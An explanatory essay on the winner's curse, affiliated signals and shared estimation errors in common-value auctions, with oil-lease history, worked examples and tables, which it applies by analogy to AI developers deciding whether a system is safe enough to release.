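# Affiliated signals in common-value auctions as a model of AI developers' correlated risk judgments

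## Auctions for an object whose common value nobody knows

In a common-value auction, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but no bidder knows how much. Drilling rights are the usual example. A stretch of seabed holds the same oil whoever pumps it, and each company has only its own geologists' estimate of how much is there. The company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, and so tends to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. Since the late 1960s, they have worked out how a rational bidder should correct for it, including when bidders rely on overlapping evidence and err in the same direction. Developers of advanced AI face a decision that looks similar. Each must judge whether a new system is safe enough to release, none knows for certain, and they rely on some of the same tests and research.

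### Values, signals and auction rules

In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the object is worth to her, and nobody else's opinion bears on it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where how much one guest would enjoy the evening is no evidence of how much another would. Its contrasting example is a raw diamond that several dealers want to cut and resell. The stones will fetch about the same price whoever cuts them, but the dealers differ in expertise and in how long they have had to examine the diamond, so each could estimate the price better by seeing the others' estimates. An object's value is at least partly common if seeing rivals' estimates would change a bidder's own estimate of what it is worth to her, a test that Rasmusen (2006) applies to US Treasury bills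 in *Auctions*.

Most real auctions combine private and common values. A gas field's value to an energy company depends on the size of the reservoir, which is the same for every bidder, and on the company's own extraction costs, which differ between bidders. In the pure common-value case, the object is worth the same unknown amount, V, to every bidder. Bidder i's estimate of V is called that bidder's signal, X_i.

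In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A second-price auction is the same, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending, or English, auction, the price rises openly until one bidder is left. Bidders who stay in can watch others drop out, and so learn something about their rivals' estimates before committing themselves.

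In a first-price auction, a bidder has a reason to bid less than the object is worth to her, even when she knows that value exactly. *Auction Theory* (Levin, 2004) points out that bidding the full value guarantees a profit of zero, so she bids somewhat less and accepts a smaller chance of winning in return for a profit if she wins. Bidding below one's own estimate is called bid shading. Oil companies ran into a second reason to shade, which applies when the object has a common value and is unrelated to wanting a profit.

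### The Gulf of Mexico leases

In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining, an American oil company, won virtually everything it bid on at a Gulf of Mexico lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked in the company's research department, later told the story to AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine. Management asked the researchers for a remedy, and at the next sale Capen's colleague William Campbell cut the bids by 30 percent or so. But to fix the same problem, the geologists had also lowered their estimates of the chance of success, and the geophysicists had reduced their estimates of the targets' size. Together these corrections made the bids so low that Atlantic bought nothing.

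Campbell and Robert Clapp then built a simulation that ran the bidding 20,000 times with random estimation errors. From 1967 the company used it to set its offshore bids. These were about 30 percent of its estimate of a lease's value, varying with the competition and the uncertainty.

The government sold these leases in something close to a textbook common-value auction, with several companies estimating the same deposit from noisy data and bidding under first-price rules. According to *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions* (Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, 1987), companies could survey a tract with seismic equipment before the sale but could not drill on it. Each then submitted a sealed bid. The highest bidder paid its bid at once, got five years to explore, and owed the government a sixth of the revenue from any oil or gas.

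Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their explanation in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), which introduced the phrase "winner's curse". They started from the industry's returns. Excluding the years before 1950, when land was cheap, the Gulf had "paid off at something less than the local credit union" (reprinted in Thaler's *The Winner's Curse*, 1988). They argued that a company's estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids on and still be too high on average across the tracts it wins, because it tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. A formal model in *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported this hypothesis and showed that it holds well beyond oil.

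The bids showed how widely estimates could differ. Rasmusen reports that the twelve bids on one tract off Texas in 1968 ranged from $0.4 million to $43.5 million. At the Alaska North Slope sale of 1969, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler rightly notes that such gaps do not prove anyone irrational. A company can shade its bid correctly and still have made by far the largest estimate.

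The evidence is mixed on whether the returns were as bad as the three engineers thought. Thaler cites a 1983 study by Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen of 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969. At a discount rate of 12.5 percent, the companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease, and 62 percent of the leases were dry. Hendricks and colleagues examined largely the same sales with a lower discount rate and found that companies made money overall. But in areas where nobody had drilled before, profits fell as the number of bidders rose, and were negative on tracts that drew seven or more. Failing to allow for the winner's curse would produce this pattern. Hendricks and colleagues think it equally plausible that the companies bid sensibly but did not know how many rivals they had on each tract, and so paid too much on the crowded ones and too little on the others.

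Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna (2020), in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry in US Offshore Oil Lease Auctions*, note that formal evidence for common values in drilling auctions has been limited, because auctions differ in ways that the data do not record. Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, consider it exceedingly difficult to establish a winner's curse from field data. The statistical argument for the curse does not depend on the oil leases, which are better evidence of where the idea came from than of how much money bidders lost to it.

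### Three bidders and one tract

Suppose a tract is worth $100 million and three companies estimate its value. Their estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors average out to zero over many such tracts. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20 million, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between $80 million and $120 million. The errors are also independent, so one company's error gives no information about another's.

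Each company's estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three estimates tends to be too high. The highest of the three errors averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero, which here is $17 million. The highest estimate therefore averages $117 million, even though no company tends to overestimate. Milgrom and Weber (1982) make the same point about mineral rights in general in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*.

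If each company bids its estimate, the winner pays $117 million on average for something worth $100 million. If all three bid $10 million below their estimates to leave room for profit, the company with the highest estimate still wins and loses $7 million on average.

A percentage discount doesn't change who wins either, as the economist John Kagel explained in AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*. If everyone bids 30 percent below their estimate, the average winning bid is about $82 million. The winner makes a profit of $18 million but had expected about $35 million based on its own estimate. Thaler calls this disappointment a milder form of the winner's curse. Kagel and Levin prefer to reserve the term for bidders who ignore the effect and suffer for it, and they complain that many theorists use it for the statistical gap alone, even when bidders have fully allowed for that gap.

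The companies that lost money asked what the tract is worth given their own estimate, E[V | X_i]. They should have asked what it is worth given their estimate and the fact that they won, E[V | X_i, i wins]. Both quantities are conditional expectations, which are averages taken only over the cases in which some condition holds. For example, the average height of adults who play professional basketball is a conditional expectation, and it is larger than the ordinary expectation, the average height of all adults.

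When all three companies follow the same bidding rule, the one with the highest estimate wins, and the highest of three estimates is $17 million too high on average. A company that had no strong opinion about the tract's value before its survey should therefore expect the tract, if it wins, to be worth $17 million less than its estimate. If its estimate is $117 million, it should treat the tract as worth $100 million.

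A company can subtract the $17 million before it knows whether it has won, because its bid matters only if it wins. A company whose estimate is $95 million will value the tract at $78 million, which is a worse guess than the one it began with, but that company will probably lose, and a losing bid costs nothing. Rasmusen explains that the bidder would like to submit one bid that applies if he loses and a lower one that applies if he wins, and since the first never matters, he can just submit the second. EconPort's *Winner's Curse*, an online handbook on auctions, advises bidders to assume that their own estimate is the highest, since a bidder will usually win only when it is.

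The table shows what happens on average when all three companies follow the same rule.

| Each company bids | Average winning bid | Average profit of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| its estimate | $117 million | –$17 million |
| its estimate minus $10 million | $107 million | –$7 million |
| its estimate minus $17 million | $100 million | 0 |
| its estimate minus $30 million | $87 million | +$13 million |

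Subtracting $17 million removes the loss but leaves no profit. The last row is roughly the equilibrium, where no company could do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. Each company there bids about $30 million below its estimate. Of this, $17 million corrects for what winning reveals, and the other $13 million leaves a profit, which is the usual reason to bid low in a first-price auction.

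How much a company should shade its bid depends on how many rivals it has. With more rivals, it has to bid closer to its estimate to have much chance of winning, but winning is also stronger evidence that its estimate was too high. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a company might feel fine about beating two or three others but should feel "ill" after beating fifty. In the example, the highest of 51 estimates would be about $45 million too high on average. Kagel's practical advice for oil auctions is to shade a little more once there are more than two or three bidders.

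How much a company should bid also depends on whether its rivals understand the problem. If they don't, they will bid too high, and a company that outbids them has probably overestimated the value by a lot. Rasmusen concludes that a company facing such rivals should shade its bid even more than usual.

### From leases to releases

The example depended on the errors being independent. Levin's notes describe companies bidding for a tract of timber after each has sampled part of the forest. If the sampled areas overlap, the estimates are unlikely to be independent. Similarly, three oil companies that relied on the same faulty seismic survey could all be $30 million too high, and comparing their estimates would not reveal the error. Milgrom and Weber's theory covers signals that move together, under a condition called affiliation, which roughly means that a high value of one signal makes high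 values of the others more likely.

AI developers are plausibly in this position. Several of them estimate the same danger, each using its own tests along with public benchmarks, published research and outside evaluations that the others also use. Let V stand for how good or bad it would be to release a certain kind of system, once its dangers are counted, and let X_i be developer i's estimate of V. The decision to release then corresponds to the bid. A developer releases when its estimate is at least as favourable as a level called its release threshold. The developer with the most favourable estimate is the most likely to release, much as the bidder with the highest estimate is the most likely to win. Philosophers have studied a closely related problem, for agents who act for the common good, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Shading a bid would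 correspond to raising the release threshold.

If that comparison holds, a developer that is ready to release while others hold back should ask, like the oil company, how much to trust its estimate given that it was the most optimistic. The example answers this for three developers with independent errors. It is harder to say how much the developer should correct its estimate when the others share part of its error.

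## Affiliated signals and the bids that follow from them

Two oil companies that survey the same tract tend to get good or bad results together, even if neither has seen the other's data, because both are measuring the same oil. If they also share a mistake, their estimates will agree even more. Affiliation, the condition in Milgrom and Weber's theory, covers both cases. It is stronger than positive correlation, and Milgrom and Weber used that extra strength to work out how rational bidders bid.

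### The affiliation inequality

Suppose a tract is equally likely to be rich or poor, and each of two companies runs a survey that is right 80 percent of the time. The surveys' errors are independent. The four possible pairs of results then have these probabilities.

| | Company B: low | Company B: high |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A: low** | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| **Company A: high** | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The signals are affiliated if the product of the two probabilities for agreement is at least as large as the product of the two for disagreement. Here they are affiliated, because the product for agreement is 0.34 × 0.34, or about 0.116, and the product for disagreement is 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.026. If the surveys were unrelated, every cell would hold 0.25 and the products would be equal, so independent signals also count as affiliated.

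The general definition makes the same comparison with any number of variables. Let z be a list that gives a value to V and to every bidder's signal, and let f(z) be the probability density of that list, which measures how likely the combination is. Take any two such lists, z and z′. Write z∨z′ for the list with the larger of the two values in each position, and z∧z′ for the list with the smaller. The variables are affiliated if, for every z and z′,

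f(z∨z′) f(z∧z′) ≥ f(z) f(z′).

In the table, z could be (low, high) and z′ could be (high, low). Then z∨z′ is (high, high), z∧z′ is (low, low), and the inequality is the comparison of products above.

Checking every pair of lists would be tedious. For a smooth density that is never zero, Milgrom and Weber use an equivalent test on the natural logarithm of f:

∂² ln f / ∂z_i ∂z_j ≥ 0 for every pair of different variables i and j.

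Raising one variable must add at least as much to ln f when the other is high as when it is low.

This test shows that signals are affiliated in the ordinary common-value auction, where the errors are independent, if they have the monotone likelihood ratio property. Let g(x | V) be the density of a company's signal x when the tract is worth V. The property holds if higher signals always favour higher values, meaning that for any two possible values of V, the density of x under the higher one divided by its density under the lower one never falls as x rises. Bell-curve errors with standard deviation σ have this property, because the logarithm of g is then –(x – V)²/2σ² plus a constant, and its mixed derivative is 1/σ², which is positive. The property can fail if extreme estimates usually come from blunders, because an extremely high estimate is then weaker evidence of a rich tract than a moderately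 high one.

When the errors are independent, the joint density is the density of V multiplied by g for each company. The logarithm of this product is a sum of terms whose mixed derivatives are never negative, so the mixed derivatives of the sum aren't negative either. V and the signals are therefore affiliated. Milgrom and Weber prove that the signals are still affiliated with each other when V is left out.

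The errors need not be independent, though. Milgrom and Weber's "generalized mineral rights model" keeps the common value but lets the companies' estimates depend on each other even when V is known. If the errors are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation, the test holds for any correlation that is at least zero and less than one. For example, each estimate could equal V plus a shared error and a private error.

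The bidding results rely on two consequences of affiliation. First, the expected value of V never falls when any bidder's signal rises. Second, the highest of the rivals' signals is affiliated with a bidder's own signal and with V, so she can treat the most optimistic rival as her only opponent.

### Bidding when the winner pays the second-highest bid

Let Y be the highest signal among a bidder's rivals. Milgrom and Weber define

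v(x, y) = E[V | X_i = x, Y = y],

which is the expected value of the tract to a company whose own signal is x and whose most optimistic rival has signal y. Suppose there are only two companies, with equally accurate bell-curve estimates and no strong opinion beforehand. Then v(x, y) is just the average of the two estimates. If one company's estimate is $110 million and the other's is $100 million, v is $105 million.

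In a second-price auction, it is an equilibrium for every company to bid v(x, x), what the tract would be worth if the company's most optimistic rival had the same signal.

The proof is short. Suppose all the rivals follow this rule and the highest rival signal is y. The highest rival bid is then v(y, y), which is what our company pays if it wins. The tract is worth v(x, y) to it on average, so its expected profit from winning is

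v(x, y) – v(y, y).

Because v rises with the company's own signal, this profit is positive when y is below x and negative when y is above x. The company therefore wants to win exactly when its signal is the highest. A bid of v(x, x) achieves this, since v(x, x) is larger than v(y, y) exactly when x is larger than y. No other bid does better, so no company gains by departing from the rule.

In the two-company example, a company with an estimate of $110 million bids $110 million. If its rival's estimate is $100 million, the company wins and pays $100 million for something worth $105 million on average. If the rival's estimate is $120 million, winning would mean paying $120 million for something worth $115 million, so the company is better off losing.

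This company deducts nothing from its estimate because it bids as if a rival had the same estimate, and with only two companies that would confirm its own. With three companies, a tie for the highest estimate also means that the third estimate was lower, so v(x, x) is below x. If the errors have the $20 million standard deviation used earlier, the difference is $6.5 million with three companies and $10.7 million with four.

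A correction of $6.5 million is enough because of the payment rule, even though the highest of three estimates is still $17 million too high on average. A small change in the bid affects the outcome only when the best rival bid is very close. When both rivals bid far below the company, it wins anyway, and though the tract is probably worth much less than it thought, it also pays much less. *The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) describes a low rival bid in this kind of auction as bad news about the value and good news about the price.

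This equilibrium is more fragile than its private-value counterpart. In a second-price auction, a bidder who knows what an object is worth to her should bid that amount whatever anyone else does, but a company bidding for a common value should bid v(x, x) only if its rivals do too. *Signal Structure and Strategic Information Acquisition* (Brinkman, Wellman and Page, 2014) also mentions a stranger equilibrium, in which one bidder bids a very high amount and the other bids nothing, but sets such equilibria aside as implausible.

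### Bidding when the winner pays her own bid

In a first-price auction, a company that bids v(x, x) could earn more by bidding less. To find the best bid, suppose the rivals follow a rule b that increases with their signals. Let H(y | x) be the probability that every rival's signal is at most y, given the company's own signal x, and let h(y | x) be the corresponding density.

Now suppose the company bids slightly more, as if its signal were x + dx. The increase costs it b′(x) dx whenever it was going to win anyway, which has probability H(x | x). In return, it also wins when the best rival's signal is between x and x + dx. This has probability h(x | x) dx, and the win is worth v(x, x) – b(x). In equilibrium the cost and the gain must balance:

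b′(x) H(x | x) = [v(x, x) – b(x)] h(x | x).

A company with the lowest possible signal bids its full v(x, x), since otherwise it could gain by bidding a little more. Starting from there, the solution is

b(x) = ∫ v(a, a) dL(a | x), where L(a | x) = exp(–∫ h(s | s)/H(s | s) ds).

The integral for b runs over a from the lowest possible signal to x, and the integral inside L runs over s from a to x.

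The formula makes the first-price bid a weighted average of the second-price bids v(a, a) that companies with signals of x or less would make. The weights come from L and depend on the ratio h/H, which is the density of the best rival's signal at the company's own signal, given that no rival's is higher. When this ratio is large, the best rival's signal is probably close to the company's own, so most of the weight falls on signals near x and the company shades its bid only a little. The company shades a lot when the ratio is small, because the weight then spreads over much lower signals.

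With three companies and the same bell-curve errors, h/H is constant at 1 per $23.6 million. The weights therefore fall off exponentially, and the weighted average signal is $23.6 million below x. Since v(a, a) is $6.5 million below a, the company bids $30.1 million below its estimate. This is the same $30 million of shading as in the earlier three-company example. Less of it counts as a correction here, because the $6.5 million corrects for a tie, which implies a smaller overestimate than an outright win does.

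The calculation above shows only that a small change in the bid doesn't raise the company's expected profit. To rule out large changes, Milgrom and Weber use affiliation again to show that H(y | x)/h(y | x) never rises with the company's own signal x. A company bidding above or below the formula's value therefore gains by moving its bid toward that value.

### Bad news and strong rivals

Affiliation affects the first-price bid in two opposing ways. Winning is bad news about the value, which lowers v(x, x) and therefore the bid. But a company with a high signal should also expect its rivals to have high signals, which makes shading riskier and so raises the bid.

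If the three companies had the same estimates but private values, the tract would be worth exactly x to a company whose estimate is x. Then v(x, x) would equal x, L would be unchanged, and each company would bid $23.6 million below its estimate. The other $6.5 million of shading is the effect of the bad news, which appears only when the value is common. Haile, Hong and Shum built a statistical test on this difference in *Nonparametric Tests for Common Values at First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*. They use the bids to estimate what each bidder expects the object to be worth if she wins. This estimate should fall as the number of opponents grows if the value is common, but should not depend on that number if values are private.

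An example with two companies that have private values shows the effect of strong rivals alone. Estimates average $100 million across tracts, with a standard deviation of $30 million, and one company's estimate is $130 million. It considers bidding as if its estimate were $125 million. If its rival's estimate is independent of its own, it would lose about 5 percent of the auctions it would otherwise win. But if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, it should expect its rival's estimate to be about $124 million, and the same cut would lose it about 17 percent of its wins. It therefore has more reason to keep its bid high. For this reason, *Testing affiliation in private-values models of first-price auctions using grid distributions* (de Castro and Paarsch, 2010) compares strong affiliation to fierce competition.

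But more rivals do not always mean higher bids, even with private values. Pinkse and Tan (2005) point out in *The Affiliation Effect in First-Price Auctions* that winning is also evidence that the competition was weaker than the winner had thought. This effect can outweigh the extra competition from another bidder, and they prove that in a large class of auctions the equilibrium bid does not increase with the number of bidders.

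Whether bad news or strong rivals matters more depends on how much of the error the companies share and how much they knew beforehand, not on affiliation alone. For AI developers it helps to separate the two effects, because v(x, y) is about what to believe and L is about how much to pay. A developer judging whether a system is safe has to decide what to believe even if it doesn't want to beat anyone.

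### What bidders learn from watching each other

Milgrom and Weber study an English auction in which the price rises continuously, everyone sees who quits and when, and nobody can return. While all the bidders are still in, each stays until the price reaches what the object would be worth if every rival had her signal. Once someone quits, the others can work out that bidder's signal from the price and use it to estimate the object's value.

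Suppose three companies with no strong opinion beforehand estimate a tract's value at $120 million, $105 million and $90 million. The most pessimistic quits when the price reaches $90 million. The company with the $105 million estimate then supposes that its remaining rival has the same estimate. It averages $105 million, $105 million and $90 million, and quits at $100 million. The winner pays $100 million for the tract, which is worth $105 million on average, given all three estimates.

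For a tract worth $100 million, with the same errors as before, the three kinds of auction give these averages.

| Auction | What a company with estimate x does | Average price | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | bids x – $30.1 million | $86.8 million | $13.2 million |
| Second-price | bids x – $6.5 million | $93.5 million | $6.5 million |
| English | stays until the price reaches x; after one rival quits at price p, stays until (2x + p)/3 | $94.4 million | $5.6 million |

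Milgrom and Weber prove that this order holds generally for risk-neutral bidders with affiliated signals, though the prices can be equal in special cases. In the English auction, the remaining bidders can infer the losers' estimates, which weakens the winner's curse and lets them safely bid higher. *Open vs. Sealed* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) simulates auctions for trading opportunities on the Ethereum blockchain and finds that the English and second-price formats earn 17 percent more than the first-price format with five bidders and moderate correlation. The simulated bidders had private values, so the gap did not come from a winner's curse. Milgrom and Weber also use affiliation to analyze what happens when the seller publishes evidence, and how bidders fare when they know nothing that a rival doesn't.

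### When signals are correlated but not affiliated

Two signals can have a strong positive correlation without being affiliated, as in this example with three possible estimates.

| | Company B: low | Company B: medium | Company B: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A: low** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Company A: medium** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Company A: high** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.75, but the estimates are not affiliated. Every set of four cells formed by two rows and two columns has to pass the test, and the four in the top left fail because 0.3 × 0 is less than 0.1 × 0.1. The argument about strong rivals also fails here, because a company has a 25 percent chance of facing a rival with a medium estimate if its own estimate is low, and no chance if its own is medium.

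Normally distributed variables can also be positively correlated without being affiliated when there are three or more of them. Suppose two companies' signals each have a correlation of 0.8 with V and a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Affiliation requires the correlation between the signals to be at least 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Because it is only 0.5, the companies' errors are negatively correlated for a given V, so when one company overestimates V, the other is more likely to underestimate it.

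De Castro and Paarsch tested for affiliation in 278 auctions of Michigan road-resurfacing contracts, each with three bidders. The lowest bid won, and the signals were the firms' estimates of their own costs. De Castro and Paarsch adjusted the bids for the state engineer's cost estimate, sorted them into low, medium and high, and compared how well different assumptions fitted the results. Requiring affiliation lowered the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, only from –715.72 to –716.49, while assuming independence lowered it to –784.67. They therefore did not reject affiliation. A coarser version of the test, with only low and high bids, was inconclusive.

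This is good evidence that the firms' costs were related, but much weaker evidence of affiliation. Three bidders with three levels each make 27 possible combinations, which is a lot to estimate from 278 auctions. De Castro and Paarsch also warn that the firms may have known things about each job that the data do not record, which would make their signals look more closely related than they were. They cite Li and Zhang's study of timber sales in Oregon, which found only a small degree of affiliation.

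The bidding results can still hold when affiliation fails. De Castro had earlier shown that first-price auctions with private values have a well-behaved equilibrium under a condition weaker than affiliation. Milgrom and Weber also assume that the bidders are symmetric, with equally good information and the same kind of stake. Reny and Zamir (2004) later proved in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions* that equilibria in which higher signals lead to higher bids also exist for bidders who differ, as long as their signals are affiliated.

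Milgrom and Weber also assume that a single number can represent everything a bidder knows, which may be harder to satisfy for AI developers. That number has to summarize her evidence about both the object and the other bidders' signals. Two developers could reach the same estimate of a system's safety, one from a public benchmark and the other from a private experiment. The one that used the benchmark would know much more about what its rivals had seen, but its estimate alone would not reflect that.

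### Looking at different parts of the same object

So far, each signal has been a noisy measurement of V. *Interpreted and generated signals* (Hong and Page, 2009) calls such signals generated and contrasts them with interpreted signals, which people form by predicting an object's value from some of its features. For example, one person might judge a used car by its mileage and another by the sound of its engine. Generated signals are usually assumed to be independent given the value, but the paper shows that interpreted signals are unlikely to be.

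Wellman and colleagues give an example in which affiliation fails. An object has two features, each independently good or bad with equal probability. It is worth 1 if at least one feature is good and 0 otherwise, and each of two bidders sees a different feature. If the object is worth 1 and the first bidder saw a bad feature, the second must have seen a good one. The inequality fails for the two cases in which exactly one bidder saw a good feature. The object is worth 1 in both cases, and each has probability 1/4, so the product of their probabilities is 1/16. Taking the smaller value of each variable across the two cases gives an object worth 1 with two bad features, which is impossible, so the product on the other side is 0.

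The signals and the value together are therefore not affiliated, but the signals alone are, because they are independent. Wellman and colleagues show that affiliation among the signals is enough for Milgrom and Weber's second-price equilibrium when better features also mean a higher expected value. Their analysis of first-price auctions also carries over, including the winner's curse and the lower bids that correct for it.

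Errors in interpreted signals can also offset each other. Hong and Page find that when people's interpreted predictions are independent, their correctness is negatively correlated. Suppose two people predict whether an object is good or bad, and each says "good" half the time and is right 70 percent of the time. If their predictions are independent, they disagree half the time, and whenever they disagree exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes were independent instead, exactly one would be right only 42 percent of the time. So when one is wrong, the other is more likely than usual to be right. Two AI developers who tested the same system for different dangers might be in this position, and their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between two developers who had run the same test.

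Competing bidders may choose to investigate the same thing even when they would learn more between them by splitting up. Brinkman and colleagues studied a model of two companies that can each investigate either the oil or the gas under a tract, but not both. If the tract has value only when both resources are good, and both companies do investigate, then in equilibrium they investigate the same resource unless their surveys are perfectly accurate. A company profits only when its own result is good and its rival's is bad. If both investigated the oil, the rival's bad result cancels out the company's good one, but if the rival investigated the gas, its bad result means that the gas is probably bad and the tract worthless.

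## How shared errors change the winner's curse and bid shading

Winkler and Brooks (1980), in *Competitive Bidding with Dependent Value Estimates*, modelled bidders whose errors can depend on each other. A bidder's error is the difference between what she expects the object to be worth and what it is worth. Winkler and Brooks studied how dependence between errors affects the winner's curse and worked out the best bids. In the version below, each error has a shared part and a private part. The curse weakens as the shared part makes up more of the error, but bidders can't detect that part by comparing estimates.

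### Splitting the error in two

Bidder i's signal is

X_i = V + C + e_i,

where C is the shared error, which is the same for everyone, and e_i is bidder i's private error. For three oil companies, C might come from a faulty survey that all three bought, and e_i from the way company i's own geologists read it. V, C and the private errors are independent of each other, and all the errors follow bell curves centred on zero.

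Let σ be the standard deviation of one bidder's total error, C + e_i. The error correlation ρ is the shared fraction of the variance σ², so the shared error has variance σ_C² = ρσ² and each private error has variance (1 – ρ)σ². If σ is $20 million and ρ is 0.5, the shared error and each private error have a standard deviation of $14.1 million.

V and the signals are affiliated in this model. The easiest way to show it is to add the sum T = V + C to the list of variables. If f is the density of V, the logarithm of the joint density of V, T and the signals is

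ln f(V) – (T – V)²/2σ_C² – Σ(X_i – T)²/2(1 – ρ)σ² + a constant.

The mixed derivative is 1/σ_C² for V and T, 1/((1 – ρ)σ²) for T and any signal, and zero for every other pair. None is negative, so the variables are all affiliated, and Milgrom and Weber proved that affiliated variables remain affiliated when one is left out. This argument holds for any ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, as in the ordinary model, and at ρ = 1 all the signals are identical.

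The list has to include V + C instead of C. V, C and the signals together fail the test because, when a company's estimate is high, a richer tract makes a large shared error less likely.

### The average excess of the highest estimate

Since C raises or lowers every estimate by the same amount, the bidder with the highest estimate is the one with the highest private error:

max X_i = V + C + max e_i.

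C averages zero, and the private errors are independent with standard deviation σ√(1 – ρ). The highest estimate is therefore too high on average by

σ√(1 – ρ) · m_n,

where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A textbook chapter, *The Winner’s Curse and Linkage*, lists m_n as 0.56 for two bidders, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. It advises bidders to subtract m_n·σ from their estimates, which is the right correction when errors are independent and nobody knew anything beforehand. With shared errors it is too large.

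The table gives results for five bidders when σ is 1.

| Error correlation ρ | Average excess of the highest estimate | How often the highest estimate is too high | Standard deviation of the error in the average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 97% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 83% | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 65% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 |

At ρ = 0.5, the shared error C has the same spread as each private error. The highest estimate is too low only if –C is larger than all five private errors. Because –C and the private errors are six interchangeable draws, –C is the largest one time in six. The highest estimate is therefore too high five times in six, or 83 percent of the time.

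The winner's curse disappears at ρ = 1 because nobody is more optimistic than anyone else. The winner's estimate and the average of all five are then as inaccurate as any single estimate. When errors are independent, the average is quite accurate, but the highest estimate is badly biased.

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to calculate averages like these for any common correlation from the averages for independent errors. Their result also covers negative correlations, which a shared error cannot produce but which can arise when bidders look at different features of an object. Negative correlation makes the bidders' combined information more accurate but worsens the winner's curse. The lowest correlation that five errors can all have with each other is –0.25, at which the errors always cancel. The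 average of the five estimates is then exactly right, but the highest estimate is too high by 1.30σ on average.

In insurance the lowest quote wins, so the insurer that most underestimates claims tends to get the business. A group of British actuaries, the Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009), derived the same formula for this case. In their model, each insurer charges a flat amount plus β times its estimate of the claims. The curse then costs the market an average of βσ√(1 – ρ)·m_n per policy, shared equally among the n insurers. Their σ and ρ describe the estimates themselves, which vary together partly because the true cost of claims varies. The formula is the same because σ√(1 – ρ) is still the standard deviation of the part of each estimate private to the insurer. The actuaries were most struck by how many variables dropped out of the formula, including how much claims vary and how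 well the estimates track them.

The working party also simulated insurers with independent errors, each quoting 100 on average with a standard deviation of 10. With two insurers the cheapest quote averaged 94.4, and with ten it averaged 84.6. If the insurers had shared half of the error variance, the average for ten would have been about 89 according to the formula.

### Choosing between options of different value

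A single decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value has the same problem. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that she should expect to be disappointed even if every estimate is unbiased. Andrew Gelman (2026) notes in *The optimizer's curse* that the mathematics resembles that of the winner's curse, and that the decision-maker may well be choosing correctly. Her mistake is expecting the option to be as good as its estimate.

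With three equally good options and independent errors of standard deviation 1, the average disappointment is 0.85, the same as m_3. Smith and Winkler found that positive correlation between the estimates reduces the disappointment, while positive correlation between the true values increases it. An error shared by all the estimates doesn't change which option looks best, but when the options are close in true value, errors that differ between them have more influence on which one does.

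The model with shared and private errors can quantify the second effect. Suppose the true values of three options also have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent. The average disappointment is 0.60 if the true values are unrelated, 0.69 if they have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.85 if they are always equal, as in a common-value auction.

Most real auctions also have some private value, so it matters how quickly the curse fades as true values move apart. A simulation error made Smith and Winkler's original figures overstate how quickly it fades. Their 2007 correction covers three options whose true values are evenly spaced.

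| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment, original | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the corrected figures, someone whose options differ by one standard deviation of the error usually chooses the right one, but her disappointment is still almost two-thirds of the original.

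An error shared by all the options doesn't cancel when a decision-maker compares the best one with doing nothing. If a consultant has overestimated the profit from each of three projects by $10 million, he may rank them correctly, but all three may still lose money.

### Bids when nobody had a prior opinion

Suppose bidders have a flat prior on V, meaning that every value seems equally likely to them before they see their signals. A bidder then learns nothing about C from a high estimate, since she has no reason to think it too high for a tract of this kind. Her best guess of C is zero, so her best guess of V equals her best guess of V + C.

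The bidders are therefore in the same position as bidders competing for an object worth V + C with independent errors of standard deviation σ√(1 – ρ). The earlier results for bell-curve errors still hold with σ√(1 – ρ) in place of σ. In a second-price auction, each company bids v(x, x), the tract's expected value if its most optimistic rival had the same signal. With five bidders, this bid is 0.69σ below the company's estimate when errors are independent and 0.69σ√(1 – ρ) below it when they have correlation ρ.

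For the three oil companies with a total error of $20 million, the amounts are as follows.

| ρ | Average excess of the highest estimate | Second-price shading | First-price shading | Winner's average profit, first-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16.9 million | $6.5 million | $30.1 million | $13.2 million |
| 0.5 | $12.0 million | $4.6 million | $21.3 million | $9.3 million |
| 0.9 | $5.4 million | $2.1 million | $9.5 million | $4.2 million |
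| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

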